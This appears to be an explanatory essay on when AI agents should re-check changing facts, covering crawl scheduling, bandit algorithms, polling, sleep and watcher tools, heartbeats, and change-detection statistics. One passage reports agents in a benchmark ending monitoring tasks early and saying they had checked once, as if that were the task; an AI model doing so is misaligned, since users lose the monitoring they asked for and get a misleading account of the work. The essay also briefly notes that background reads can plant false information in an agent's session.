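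Some facts change too often to be worth checking on a schedule. A check keeps the agent's copy correct only until the next change, so on average it saves at most *l/r*, the daily loss times the average number of days between changes. For the refund policy, this limit is $600. For a price that changed every half hour, with the same $20 daily loss, the limit would be 42 cents, so scheduled checks at $0.50 each would cost more than they saved. The agent should look up such a price when it needs it, if the decision is important enough to justify the check.

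### Many facts and one budget

Search engines answer from stored copies of pages that change without notice, and they can't revisit every page constantly. Cho and Garcia-Molina asked how to divide a fixed number of visits among pages to keep the largest possible share of the copies correct at any time. They call this share freshness.

Cho and Garcia-Molina found that visiting every page equally often works better than visiting pages in proportion to how often they change, whatever the mix of change rates. They explain why with two pages. One changes once a day, and the other changes nine times a day, once at an unknown moment in each ninth of the day. The crawler (the program that fetches the pages) can make only one visit. If it visits the slow page at midday, there is a one-half chance that the page has already changed, in which case the new copy will be correct for the remaining half day,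 so the average gain is a quarter of a day. If it visits the fast page halfway through one of those ninths, the chance is the same, but the new copy will be correct for only an eighteenth of a day, so the average gain is 1/36 of a day, a ninth as much.

Visiting every page equally often is not the best way to divide the visits either. In another of their examples, five pages change between one and five times a day, and the crawler makes a total of five visits a day.

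| Changes per day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day for the most correct copies | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Visits per day for the lowest average age | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.09 |

The page that changes most often gets no visits at all. In the best division, slightly increasing visits to any of the other four pages would add about 0.22 days of correctness per extra visit. A visit to the fifth page can't add more than 0.2 days, the average time before it changes again, so the crawler gains more by visiting one of the others. By their formula, this division keeps 37.4% of the copies correct on average, compared with 36.5% for equal visits and 31.7% for proportional ones. Most of the improvement over proportional visits therefore comes from switching to equal visits.

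The goal in the last row of the table is instead to minimize age, which is the time since a copy went out of date, or zero if the copy is correct. The age of a neglected page grows without limit, so the crawler can't abandon the fifth page and visits it slightly more often than the others. Which goal suits an agent depends on how its losses build up. The refund agent loses $20 a day however long ago the policy changed, so freshness is the right measure. For an agent that tracks warehouse stock, the error grows with every sale it misses, so age is the better measure.

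The limit *l/r* also depends on how important a fact is. Suppose a courier's delivery estimate changes four times a day, and being wrong about it costs the shop $20 a day, the same as being wrong about the refund policy. A check can then save at most $5 for the estimate and $600 for the policy. If money for checks runs short, the agent should stop the scheduled checks of the estimate first and look it up when a customer asks about a delivery.

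### When updating costs something too

So far, looking has had a cost but changing anything has not. *Optimal price setting with observation and menu costs* (Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello, 2010) models a firm that pays for both. The firm's ideal price wanders at random. The firm pays one fixed cost, φ, to find out its ideal price and another, ψ, to change the price it charges. Its loss at any moment is *B* times the square of the gap between the two prices.

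If changing the price is free, the problem is almost the same as the refund agent's. The expected squared gap *t* days after the last look is σ²t, where σ is the typical size of a day's movement. The average loss over an interval of *T* days is therefore Bσ²T/2 a day, and the best interval is again a square root, √(2φ/(Bσ²)).

With both costs, the firm sometimes looks and then does nothing, because the gap is too small to justify a new price. After a price change, the best time to the next look is approximately

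T = √(2(φ + qψ)/(Bσ²)),

where *q* is the probability that the look will lead to a change. A look now costs more on average, because it may lead to a further expense, so the firm looks less often. If it leaves a gap uncorrected, it should look again sooner, by (gap/σ)² days, since the gap may soon become too large to leave. For example, suppose the shop quotes a delivery time, the true time typically moves by half a day from one day to the next, and the agent would normally look again in ten days. If it finds the quote wrong by one day and decides that this isn't worth correcting, it should come back after six days rather than ten.

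Firms seem to review their prices more often than they change them. In the surveys that Alvarez and colleagues collected, the median firm in the euro area reviews its prices 2.7 times a year and changes them once, while the median British firm reviews four times and changes twice. The researchers warn that the exact ratios are uncertain because the questionnaires offered only coarse choices, such as "yearly" or "quarterly".

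The refund policy jumps rather than drifts, so the cost of updating affects the best interval differently. Suppose each update costs *k*, because someone has to correct the agent's notes and test its answers. With one change every 30 days, the shop spends up to k/30 a day on updates. This reduces what it gains by finding changes promptly, so *l* becomes l − rk in the formula for the best interval. An update cost of $30 lowers this term from $20 to $19, which hardly changes the interval. A cost of $450 lowers it to $5 and doubles the best interval to about two and a half days. At $600, an update costs as much as the shop would lose by following the old policy until the next change, so it has no reason to check.

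An agent may therefore check rarely because its notes take a lot of work to correct, even if checking is easy. *Optimal Price Setting With Observation and Menu Costs* (2011), the journal version of the same work, makes this point about firms, which may observe rarely because changing prices is costly. Making the policy page faster to read would do little to make such an agent check more often.

### Options that nobody tries

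An agent can't look up some facts and can learn them only by acting. Suppose the shop's agent chooses between two couriers, and in March it stopped using one of them, Northline, because its parcels arrived late. The agent will notice from its own deliveries if the other courier gets worse. But if Northline gets better, the agent won't find out unless it sends a parcel with Northline and risks another late delivery.

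A bandit problem, named after the slot machine, is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) studied bandit problems in which payoffs change suddenly at unknown times. They measured a strategy by its regret, which is how much less it earns on average than a player who always picks the currently best option.

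UCB, a standard strategy, adds a margin to each option's average payoff so far and picks the option with the highest total. The margin shrinks as the option gets more trials. If payoffs never change, UCB tries a poor option only about log *T* times in *T* rounds, and its regret grows at the same rate.

This efficiency is a weakness when payoffs can change. Garivier and Moulines prove that if a strategy has regret *R* when nothing changes, then under mild conditions some pattern of changes gives it a regret of at least a constant times *T/R*. The rounds can be divided into equal stretches, with the poor option becoming the best one during only one of them. A strategy that rarely tries this option will hardly try it at all in most stretches, so it can't detect a change that happens in one of those. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, a strategy with a regret of log *T*, about 9, when nothing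 changes can have a regret of *T*/log *T*, about 1,090, when something does. By the same bound, no strategy can keep its regret below √*T*, or 100, in both cases, so a strategy that can follow changes has to waste some trials when there are none.

They also ran a simulation with 10,000 rounds and three options, which paid off with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The third probability rose to 0.9 at round 3,000 and fell back to 0.4 at round 5,000. UCB detected the rise quickly because it had tried the third option so little that the margin was still wide. After the fall, UCB took very long to return to the first option because the third option's old successes kept its average high. After 2,000 rounds at 0.9, an option's average stays above 0.5 for another 8,000 rounds at 0.4.

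Two modified versions did much better, one by giving old results less weight and the other by using only the most recent ones. Neither signals that a change has happened, which would take a further rule. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and a change rate of *r* per round, Garivier and Moulines suggest keeping about the last 2√(−log(r)/r) results. With one change every 1,000 rounds, this is about 166 results. If the shop sends ten parcels a day, the agent would stop counting Northline's late deliveries after about 17 days and try Northline again.

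### Is it best to look every time?

Getting a fact wrong usually does much more harm than looking it up, so an agent should always check in a case like the lamp customer's. Whether it should always check in general depends on how much time or money a check takes, how much attention it needs, and how many facts there are to check.

Fifty cents is a lot to pay for opening a page. If a check cost half a cent, the best interval for the refund policy would drop to about three hours, and the total cost to 8 cents a day. A hundredfold fall in price justifies only ten times as many checks, because the best interval is proportional to the square root of the price. But many checks involve more than opening a page. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (Di, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to log in to a supplier's portal to see whether an order has passed inspection,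 which can take several tool calls and paid access. In one of the paper's tests, a learned rule for choosing checks made 42–54% fewer of them and kept at least 99.9% of the quality.

Information takes attention to use, even when it is free. The economic literature that Alvarez and colleagues review includes models in which a firm receives news continuously but has limited capacity to process it. Agents have similar limits. In the clinic experiment, the agent had 48 actions to book an appointment, so 16 queries would have used a third of them. In the city simulation, agents that had seen every relevant event still made the wrong decision more than half the time. A realistic value for *c* should include the steps a check uses, the customer's waiting time, and any harm from adding unneeded text to the model's context.

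The number of assumptions is the most serious difficulty. The 15-stop itinerary rests on 45 of them, and checking them all would cost $22.50, or 50 cents each. Suppose each assumption has a 1% chance of being out of date, and an outdated one would cost the traveller $20. Each check would then save only 20 cents on average, so the agent should make none of them, although the chance that at least one assumption is wrong is 36%. The expected loss from skipping all the checks is $9. Checking becomes worthwhile if a single failure would ruin a $200 day, because each check would then be worth about $2. It also becomes worthwhile if one source covers many assumptions, such as a tourist office's page that lists every closure in the region.

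All of this requires the agent to know which assumptions it is relying on. If it doesn't realise that it is relying on a speaker being alive, it can't estimate *p* or *L* for that assumption, and even if it is instructed to always look, it won't know where. The agents that Phukan and colleagues tested could nearly always find a change when asked about it, so the effort of searching was rarely the obstacle for them.

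### What the agent would have to know

The formulas need a change rate, which an agent usually has to estimate from its own checks. Suppose it reads a page every week for 20 weeks and finds it changed 5 times. Dividing 140 days by 5 suggests a change every 28 days, but some weeks may have contained two changes that looked like one. Solving e^(−7r) = 15/20, where r is the daily change rate and 15/20 is the share of weeks without a change, corrects for this and gives one every 24 days. If the page had changed every week, the data would set no upper limit on the rate. A long period without a change is not very informative either, because a policy that changes every 20 days on average still has a 5% chance of going 60 days without one.

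A rough estimate is often good enough, since an error by a factor of four raises the cost by only about a quarter. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* also gives a schedule that minimises the worst-case cost when the chance of failure is unknown. The loss *l* affects the interval just as strongly as the change rate does, but it can't be estimated by reading the page more often.

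The formulas also assume that changes arrive independently. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested this by fetching about 720,000 pages from 270 popular websites every day from February to June 1999. For pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the Poisson prediction. They note that daily visits can't show the pattern of changes that happen more than once a day, that four months is too short to show the pattern of rare changes, and that pages updated at regular times may not fit the prediction.

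A company's policies may well be of this last kind. If managers change the refund policy only on the first of the month, one check that day, after any change has been made, costs $0.50 a month and catches every change. Different facts can also change together. Managers who rewrite the refund policy may revise the delivery charges the same afternoon, so an agent that finds one change should raise its estimate of *p* for the other. The formulas for a shared budget treat such changes as unrelated.

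Finally, a check may give the wrong answer. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* works out exact schedules for tests that take time and can fail. As a simpler calculation for the refund agent, suppose each check has a 20% chance of missing a change, perhaps because the agent gets a saved copy of the page. A change then goes unnoticed for three-quarters of an interval on average, instead of half. The best interval shrinks to about one day, and the cost rises from $0.81 to about $1.00. These figures assume that each check succeeds or fails independently of the others. Checking more often won't help if the managers agree on a new limit but forget to change the page, because the agent will keep reading the old limit and paying the wrong refunds.

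## Polling, waiting and waking: how running agents keep watch

A language model does nothing between calls, so for the refund agent to check the policy page every 30 hours, the harness (the software around the model) has to start each check. The resources each check uses depend heavily on whether the model does the checking itself.

### Five mechanisms

Suppose the managers are meeting to shorten the refund limit, and the agent should adopt the new limit as soon as it appears on the policy page.

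The agent itself could poll the page, which means checking it repeatedly on a schedule, whether or not anything has happened. The model requests the page, and the harness fetches it and adds the text to the conversation. The model reads that the limit is still 60 days and requests the page again. Every round takes at least one model call.

With a sleep tool, the model can space out these rounds. It sets a ten-minute pause, after which the harness calls it again. The model then opens the page and decides whether to pause again. The pause uses no model calls, but if the limit changes in the first minute, the agent won't detect the change for another nine. The model also has to choose the length of the pause without being able to predict when the change will come.

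A watcher is an ordinary program that checks for changes on the model's behalf. It might fetch the page once a minute and compare the text with a saved copy. If the two match, it doesn't call the model. When the line about the limit changes, it passes the difference to the model, which judges whether the change matters.

The source can also send an event. When a manager saves the new policy, the publishing software sends a message to the harness, which calls the model and tells it about the change. This removes the need to keep checking the page, but someone has to set up the message beforehand, and the harness has to be running to receive it.

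A heartbeat is a timer that wakes an agent at intervals to check its environment without a request from its user. When the timer fires, the harness sends the model a standing instruction to go through a checklist, which might cover the inbox, the calendar and the policy page. The model makes the checks, reports anything important, and stops until the timer fires again.

### What a look costs when the model does it

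A model keeps no record of earlier calls, so the harness sends it the whole conversation each time. Providers give a large discount on recently processed text that is still in their cache. Even so, *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that re-reading old text made up as much as 73% of the cost of long agent sessions.

At the listed prices for Claude Opus 5.5, re-reading a conversation of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) costs 2.2 cents, a discounted price that applies only while the conversation is cached. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, mentions a cache that expires after five minutes. When a task is set to repeat every five minutes, the software runs it 15 seconds early to stay within that limit. An agent that checked every 4 minutes and 45 seconds would pay about 28 cents an hour for re-reading.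 An agent that checked every ten minutes would pay for the whole conversation as new text each time, at least 44 cents a check, or $2.64 an hour. Letting the cache expire between checks would save money only if the checks were more than about an hour and a half apart.

Each look also adds text that every later look has to re-read. If a look takes *c* tokens, plus *h* more for each look so far, then *n* looks take

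nc + hn(n + 1)/2

tokens, which grows with the square of *n*. Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, measured this in a simulation where an agent waits for a job to finish and then reports a six-character code. The polling agents looked every 15 minutes, or 96 times in 24 hours.

| Tokens used, by length of the job | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
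| Polling, keeping all earlier results | 273 | 925 | 6,169 | 41,273 | 152,025 |
| Polling, seeing only the latest result | 198 | 626 | 2,089 | 5,993 | 11,881 |
| Agent Board | 915 | 922 | 947 | 897 | 923 |
| Plain script | 203 | 204 | 202 | 205 | 212 |

The formula closely fits the longer waits for the agent that kept everything, with *c* = 121 and *h* = 30. Over 24 hours, that agent used about 12,000 tokens on the looks themselves and about 140,000 on re-reading earlier results. An agent that saw only the latest result avoided the re-reading but still used tokens on 96 looks.

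The Agent Board is a shared list of tasks developed by Corvic AI, where all three researchers work. An agent writes a note describing what it is waiting for and ends its turn. When a job finishes, a second model, the Board Keeper, posts the news to the task whose note it matches, which wakes the agent. This takes about 920 tokens however long the wait. A plain script that watched the job and called the agent once used less than a quarter as many tokens and woke the agent sooner (after 1.4 seconds, compared with 3.8). Hunt and colleagues accept that their board does not reduce the number of tokens used in waiting, but they argue that it has other advantages, such as letting agents describe what they are waiting for in ordinary words.

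They tested this on 300 simulated boards. On 250 of them, a waiting task matched the job that had finished. The Board Keeper missed 9 of these matches (3.6%) and woke no wrong agents on any of the 300 boards. A program that matched keywords missed 132, because the note and the news often used different words for the same job. A miss is serious because the agent keeps waiting. The error rate could well be higher in real use, because each board held at most seven waiting tasks and their notes named the jobs clearly.

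### A watcher against a sleeping agent

A job has either finished or not, but most changes to a web page are irrelevant to any given task. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks in ten simulated web applications, such as an email program and a stock-trading site. In one task, the agent has to watch a job listings page and apply if a new role mentions the software Kubernetes. Scripted events change the pages over ten minutes, whatever the agent does.

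In 38 of the tasks, the agent only has to watch for an event and report it. In 42, it must also act, for example by placing an order or opening each conversation to check its contents. In the remaining 20, the condition never comes true, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching when the time runs out. An agent that always reports the event after nine and a half minutes therefore fails these 20 tasks.

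The researchers gave the agents either a sleep tool or a watcher called wait_for. To use wait_for, the model states a condition in words, such as "the refund limit has changed", and a maximum waiting time. The tool then works as follows:

1. It saves the text of the page as a baseline.
2. Every second, it takes the text again and uses an ordinary comparison program to find the passages that differ from the baseline.
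3. It drops any passages that it has already shown to a model.
4. If any are left, it asks the model whether they meet the condition. It waits at least 10 seconds between questions at first, and doubles this gap after each "no", up to a minute.
5. If the answer is "yes", it stops and hands control back to the agent.
6. It reloads the page after 3 minutes, again 6 minutes later, and then every 8 minutes, because some pages don't update by themselves.
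7. When the time runs out, it reloads once more and asks the model about all the differences from the baseline together.

If the shop added a banner about holiday opening hours to its policy page, the tool would make one short model call to check whether the change matters, get the answer "no", and leave the banner out of later calls. If "60 days" became "14 days", the tool would call the model again and get a "yes". The tool still relies on a model to judge what matters, but the model reads only the passages that have changed.

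The researchers ran the tasks at their normal length and then stretched them to as long as 40 minutes. These are the results for GPT-5.4, the best of the three models they tested.

| | wait_for, 10 minutes | sleep, 10 minutes | wait_for, 40 minutes | sleep, 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 75% | 68% | 69% | 56% |
| Median cost per task | $0.23 | $1.17 | $0.48 | $4.65 |
| Median reaction time | 51.7 s | 42.3 s | 54.8 s | 38.9 s |

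The sleeping agents were expensive because they hardly slept. The logs show that they paused for only 5 or 10 seconds at a time, or not at all. In the longer tasks, GPT-5.4 reacted about 16 seconds faster with sleep than with wait_for, for an extra $4.17. For the refund agent, 16 seconds on an old policy cost less than half a cent. (The reaction times cover only the tasks that each version completed, so they don't compare exactly the same tasks.)

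The sleeping agents also tended to end the task before the event had happened, which caused most of their failures in the 40-minute tasks. GPT-5.4 sometimes stopped with a message that it had checked the chats and found no mention of the user, as if the user had asked it to check only once. It succeeded on 14 of the 20 tasks whose condition never came true, compared with 19 when it had wait_for. Frequent waking may contribute to this, because each time the model wakes it can decide that it has finished. If it had a 2% chance of stopping at each check, it would stop early about a third of the time over 20 checks.

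GPT-5.4 was slightly more likely with wait_for than with sleep to miss an event and still be waiting at the end. It also completed fewer of the ten-minute tasks that required action, 50% with wait_for compared with 60% with sleep. The two weaker models also did worse on these tasks with wait_for. This is probably because the tool monitors only the open page, while in many of these tasks the evidence is inside a conversation or a job description.

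The difference in success rate is less certain than the difference in cost. If the two versions were equally good and their results independent, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as 69 versus 56 successes out of 100 about 6% of the time.

### Heartbeats in OpenClaw and their equivalents elsewhere

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that users reach through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Ge (2026) examined the March 2026 version in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* and reports that a heartbeat wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default. The *Heartbeat* page of OpenClaw's documentation gives the same default, or an hour with some ways of signing in to Anthropic's models.

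At each heartbeat, the software sends the model a fixed message with instructions to read a checklist file called HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and not revive old tasks from earlier chats. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with an all-clear code, which the software hides from the user. The software treats any other reply as an alert, but by default it doesn't deliver alerts to any outside channel, so a user who wants them on WhatsApp has to set this up.

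*Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the heartbeat runs in the same session as the user's conversation, so false information that the agent reads in the background can affect its later answers. Sharing the session is also expensive. OpenClaw estimates that a heartbeat takes about 100,000 tokens with the full conversation and 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. At the Opus 5.5 price for new text, 48 heartbeats a day would cost about $21 with the full conversation and at most about $1 without it.

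Checking the refund policy every half hour would be far too frequent, since its best interval is about 30 hours. OpenClaw lets users give each item on the checklist its own interval, and if no item is due, it skips the heartbeat without calling the model. Another program can also trigger a heartbeat immediately when something urgent happens.

A checklist could help agents that don't think of checking, like those in Phukan and colleagues' tests. An item such as "See whether the refund limit is still 60 days" tells the agent what to check, and the timer prompts the agent to read it. But somebody has to put the item on the list, and the agent that recommended a safari during a drought would have needed one about droughts.

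Claude Code has close equivalents to most of these mechanisms. According to Anthropic, a user can have an instruction repeated at a fixed interval, or let the model choose a delay of between one minute and one hour after each check. The model chooses short delays when a software build is about to finish and longer ones when nothing is pending. This makes sense for a build, but less so for the refund policy if its changes come at random. The model can also start a background script and receive its output line by line, which Anthropic describes as often cheaper and more responsive than repeating an instruction. Outside systems can send events directly into a session. Tasks that run on Anthropic's servers can start on events from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

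These schedules can stop without the user noticing. A repeating task in a Claude Code session expires after seven days. If it monitors a policy that changes every 30 days on average, there is only a 21% chance that the policy will change before the task expires. If the model is busy when several runs come due, the task runs once afterwards rather than once for each missed run. Anthropic explains that in the desktop version, tasks on the user's own computer run only while the app is open and the computer is awake.

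ChatGPT and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, also offer scheduled tasks. Maldaner and colleagues note that when an event can happen at any time, a fixed schedule amounts to slow polling. They also mention agents from Google and Yutori that monitor the web for users, though Google has not published how its monitoring works.

### Choosing among checks when there are few

An agent with many conditions to watch may lack the resources to check them all. Di and colleagues built BudgetPM, a system that decides which checks to make, and compared two versions of it.

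The static version considers only the current decision. Before each possible check, a simple statistical model uses information the agent already has, such as the time of day and how close a deadline is, to estimate whether the result would improve that decision. The agent makes the check if the estimate passes a threshold and the budget allows it. The researchers trained the model on recorded episodes, scoring the agent's decision with and without the result of the check.

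The sequential version can save checks for later. For each recorded episode, the researchers used full knowledge of what happened to calculate the best schedule of checks for the whole period. They then trained the same kind of statistical model to imitate these schedules without that knowledge. The model also receives the remaining budget and the time left as inputs.

Suppose the refund agent can make only two checks this week. A check on Monday would save $3 on average, one on Tuesday $2, and one on Friday $12. The static version checks on Monday and Tuesday and saves $5. An agent that looks ahead checks on Monday and Friday instead and saves $15. If the agent could make three checks, looking ahead would make no difference, because either version would check on all three days and save $17.

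The experiments followed the same pattern. In simulated weeks, an agent without a budget averaged 195 checks, and the static version did almost as well with 89. Looking ahead helped only when the budget was cut to 10 or 21 checks a week. With 31 or 42, a version trained to look ahead made the same choices as one trained to consider only the present. The researchers then kept the budget at 21 checks and added 21 occasions when a check could be useful. This created an advantage for looking ahead where there had been none, so the benefit depends on the size of the budget relative to the number of useful checks.

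Even when looking ahead helped, the gain was small. With 10 or 21 checks, the sequential version scored 1.9 to 2.6 points out of 100 higher than the best of three ordinary schedules, the one that concentrated checks around deadlines. But a planner with perfect hindsight beat one that always made the best immediate choice by only 0.7 points with 10 checks and 0.4 with 21. Most of the benefit therefore comes from recognising which checks are useful, and an agent that can make nearly all the useful checks gains little from a more complicated planner.

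### What each mechanism misses

An agent that checks at intervals can miss a change that begins and ends between checks. If concert tickets are on sale for ten minutes, an agent that checks every 30 minutes has a one-in-three chance of seeing them. SentinelBench hardly tests this, because most of its conditions stay true once met. Missing a brief change to the refund policy may even be helpful, since a limit that appears for ten minutes and then disappears is probably a typo.

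A watcher detects changes only in what it compares. If the managers published the new policy at a different address and left the old page unchanged, the watcher would never call the model. The wait_for tool compares text, so it would also miss a new limit that appeared only in a picture. A watcher on the policy page also won't detect events that the page doesn't mention, such as a postal strike.

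An agent that relies on events has a harder problem, because silence can mean that nothing has changed or that the sender has failed. The agent can also miss an event that comes too early, such as when a manager saves the new policy a few seconds before the agent subscribes to messages about it. On the Agent Board, the Board Keeper checks known events whenever an agent starts waiting. The refund agent could catch the missed change by reading the policy page once, immediately after subscribing. Events can also be wrong. Hunt and colleagues looked at 16 real tasks that agents had delegated through the board and found that three had failed, although the board listed all three as done.

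Infrequent scheduled checks can make up for lost messages. Suppose the shop's publishing software sends a free message about every change, but 5% of the messages get lost. An agent that relied on the messages alone would use an old policy 5% of the time and lose $1 a day on average. Ignoring the messages and checking every 30 hours would cost less, at $0.81 a day. Using the messages and also checking the page every five or six days would reduce the total to about $0.18 a day.

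## Telling a real change from noise

Comparing the policy page with a saved copy shows for certain whether the text has changed. Most other signs of change are less clear. If the shop's finance team rejects three of the agent's refunds in one afternoon, the managers may have shortened the time limit, or three customers may have made dishonest claims.

Suppose the agent pays ten refunds a day and finance reviews each one soon afterwards. Finance normally rejects 5% of them, for example because the parcel did arrive. When the refund policy changes and the agent doesn't notice, finance rejects 15%. That is one extra wrong refund a day, or the $20 a day that following the old policy costs the shop.

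### False alarms against delay

A false alarm occurs when the agent declares a change but nothing relevant has changed. If the agent declared a change at every rejection, it would on average detect a real change after about seven refunds, but also raise a false alarm every 20. If it waited until finance had rejected 30 of the last 100 refunds, it would almost never raise a false alarm, but it would probably miss the real change too, because a 15% rejection rate rarely produces 30 rejections in 100 refunds.

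No rule can minimise both false alarms and detection delay. The usual approach, surveyed in *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012), is to limit how often false alarms may happen and then look for the rule with the shortest detection delay. When nobody knows how likely a change is, false alarms are measured by the average time until the first one if nothing ever changes.

The oldest such rule, Walter Shewhart's control chart, uses only the latest measurement. It is simple, but without earlier measurements it can be very slow to detect small changes.

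### CUSUM: a running sum of evidence

In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from past observations. His method, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), works as follows for the refund agent:

1. Start the sum at zero.
2. When finance rejects a refund, add ln(0.15/0.05) = ln 3, or about 1.10, because a rejection is three times as likely after the change as before it.
3. When finance accepts a refund, add ln(0.85/0.95), or about −0.11, because an acceptance is slightly less likely after the change.
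4. If the sum has fallen below zero, set it back to zero.
5. If the sum has reached a threshold *b*, raise the alarm.

If finance accepts one refund, rejects the next, accepts two more and then rejects two, the sum after each decision is 0, 1.10, 0.99, 0.88, 1.97 and 3.07.

While the policy is unchanged, each refund lowers the evidence by an average of 0.95 × 0.11 − 0.05 × 1.10, or about 0.05. Without the reset, the sum would be near −51 after 1,000 ordinary refunds, and after a real change it would need about 720 more refunds to get back to zero. The reset discards old evidence of no change, because the policy could have changed since then.

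After the change, a refund raises the sum on average by

D = 0.15 × 1.0986 − 0.85 × 0.1112 = 0.0703.

Statisticians call *D* the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much evidence a typical observation gives once the change has happened. The detection delay is therefore roughly *b/D*, or about 100 refunds when the threshold *b* is 7.

The threshold also limits false alarms. If nothing has changed, the average time to the first false alarm is at least e^b observations, or about 1,100 refunds for a threshold of 7. Making false alarms ten times rarer means raising *b* by ln 10 (about 2.3), which adds about 33 refunds (2.3/0.0703) to the delay. This tradeoff is favorable because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms.

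The guarantee of 1,100 refunds is only a minimum, and the true average can be much longer. The next table adds closer approximations for this example. They account for the resets and for the sum passing the threshold by part of a step.

| Threshold | Guaranteed refunds between false alarms | Approximate true average | Average delay in refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any rejection) | 3 | 20 | 7 |
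| 4 | 55 | 1,500 | 50 |
| 7 | 1,100 | 30,000 | 90 |
| 9.3 | 11,000 | 300,000 | 125 |

If the shop wants at most one false alarm in 1,100 refunds, a threshold of 4 is probably enough, and it detects the change in about half the time a threshold of 7 takes. A designer who sets the threshold from the guarantee alone therefore gets slower detection than the shop's limit requires. With enough ordinary past data, the designer can find a better threshold by simulating the rule on it.

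Researchers have proved that, for a given average time between false alarms, no rule has a shorter average delay in detecting a change, in the worst case, than CUSUM. The proof assumes that the observations are independent, that both distributions are known, and that the change is sudden and permanent. The refund example also depends on finance applying the new policy from the first day and reviewing refunds promptly.

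The assumption about the size of the change is the least realistic, because the agent can't know in advance how many more refunds finance will reject. If the rate rose only to 10%, the sum designed for 15% would grow very slowly and take more than three times as long to reach a threshold of 7. Small changes are slow to detect even with a rule designed for them. In an example from Veeravalli and Banerjee, the average of a series of random numbers rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th number. The change is invisible in a plot, and a good rule needs about another 500 numbers to detect it.

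### Shiryaev's rule: including how often changes happen

CUSUM ignores how often the policy changes. Albert Shiryaev's rule takes this into account and tracks *p*, the probability that the change has already happened. For each new observation, it first raises *p* a little, because the change may have happened since the last observation. It then updates *p* with Bayes' rule, using the new observation.

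The arithmetic is easiest with odds, p/(1 − p). If ρ is the chance of a change between one observation and the next,

new odds = (old odds + ρ)/(1 − ρ) × L,

where *L* is how many times likelier the observation is after the change than before it. For the refund agent, *L* is 3 for a rejection and 0.895 for an acceptance. With one policy change every 30 days and ten refunds a day, ρ is 1/300.

After a long run of accepted refunds, *p* settles at about 3%, where each acceptance lowers it as much as the chance of a new change raises it. Five rejections in a row would then raise it to 9%, 23%, 48%, 74% and 89%.

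The agent declares a change when *p* reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 99%, at most 1% of its declarations come before the change. In one of Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations, where a measurement's average rose by one standard deviation, this threshold gave false alarms in 0.56% of runs and an average delay of 13.9 observations. If ρ and both distributions are constant and known, no rule with the same probability of a false alarm has a shorter average delay.

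The same *p* can also help the agent decide whether to open the policy page. Based on age alone, a five-week-old copy had a 69% chance of being out of date. That chance is much lower if finance has accepted nearly all of the agent's recent refunds. But if finance has just rejected three in a row, even a copy from yesterday may need checking.

### Observing less while a change is unlikely

These rules assume that observations take no effort, but a finance employee may need ten minutes to review a refund. In *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (2011), Banerjee and Veeravalli add a second, lower threshold to Shiryaev's rule. While *p* is below the lower threshold, the observer skips observations, and *p* rises only because time passes. The observer starts looking once *p* reaches the lower threshold, stops if *p* falls below it again, and declares a change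 if *p* passes the upper threshold.

Suppose the agent has just read the policy page, so *p* is zero, and the lower threshold is 10%. The first 32 refunds, about three days' worth, need no review. Finance reviews the 33rd. If finance accepts it, *p* drops to 9.4% and two more refunds go unreviewed. If finance rejects it, *p* rises to 26%, and the reviews continue until *p* falls below the lower threshold or rises above the upper one.

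In simulations, the two-threshold rule used up to 25% fewer observations before the change than Shiryaev's original rule, with about the same delay. Allowing a 10% longer delay increased the reduction to as much as 70%. These figures are for a shift of one standard deviation and one false alarm in 10,000 runs. The rule also did better than skipping observations at random, especially when changes were rare, because it observes more often when the evidence already suggests a change.

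The researchers had engineering uses in mind, such as battery-powered sensors that monitor a seabird colony for months and switch on sensors that use more power when something seems to have changed. An agent could similarly use finance's reviews to decide when to run a check that takes more resources.

Geng, Bayraktar and Lai (2013), in *Bayesian Quickest Change-Point Detection with Sampling Right Constraints*, study an observer who can make only a fixed number of observations. They prove that if the observer has any left, it is never best to declare a change without making one at that moment. This makes sense because unused observations have no value once monitoring ends, and making one more may prevent a false alarm.

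### Comparing two batches of messages

Unlike a refund review, which has two possible outcomes, a customer's message can differ from others in topic, length, language, politeness and many other ways, so there is no single rate to follow. The usual first step is to use a model to convert each message into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A two-sample test then measures how much two batches of embeddings differ and estimates how often a difference at least that large would arise by chance if both came from the same distribution.

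One family of tests uses nearest neighbours. Suppose we mix 100 old messages with 100 new ones and, for each old message, find the most similar of the other 199. If nothing has changed, this neighbour will also be old for about 50 of the 100 old messages. If it is old for 70 of them, the old messages are clustering together, which suggests that the new ones are different. To find out how unusual 70 is, we can shuffle the labels "old" and "new" many times and count how often the shuffled labels give 70 or more.

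In *ASK-NN*, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) count neighbours only for the old messages, as in this example, and derive formulas that make the shuffling unnecessary. Their test needs less computation than the original version, which counts neighbours for both batches. A popular alternative, which compares all pairs of messages, runs out of memory on smaller samples. They tried their test on detecting machine-written text and unsupported answers from language models, so its performance in monitoring a deployed agent is unknown.

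Other tests train a classifier to tell old messages from new ones. If it does better than chance on messages it hasn't seen, the two batches differ. This works without anyone deciding beforehand which differences to look for.

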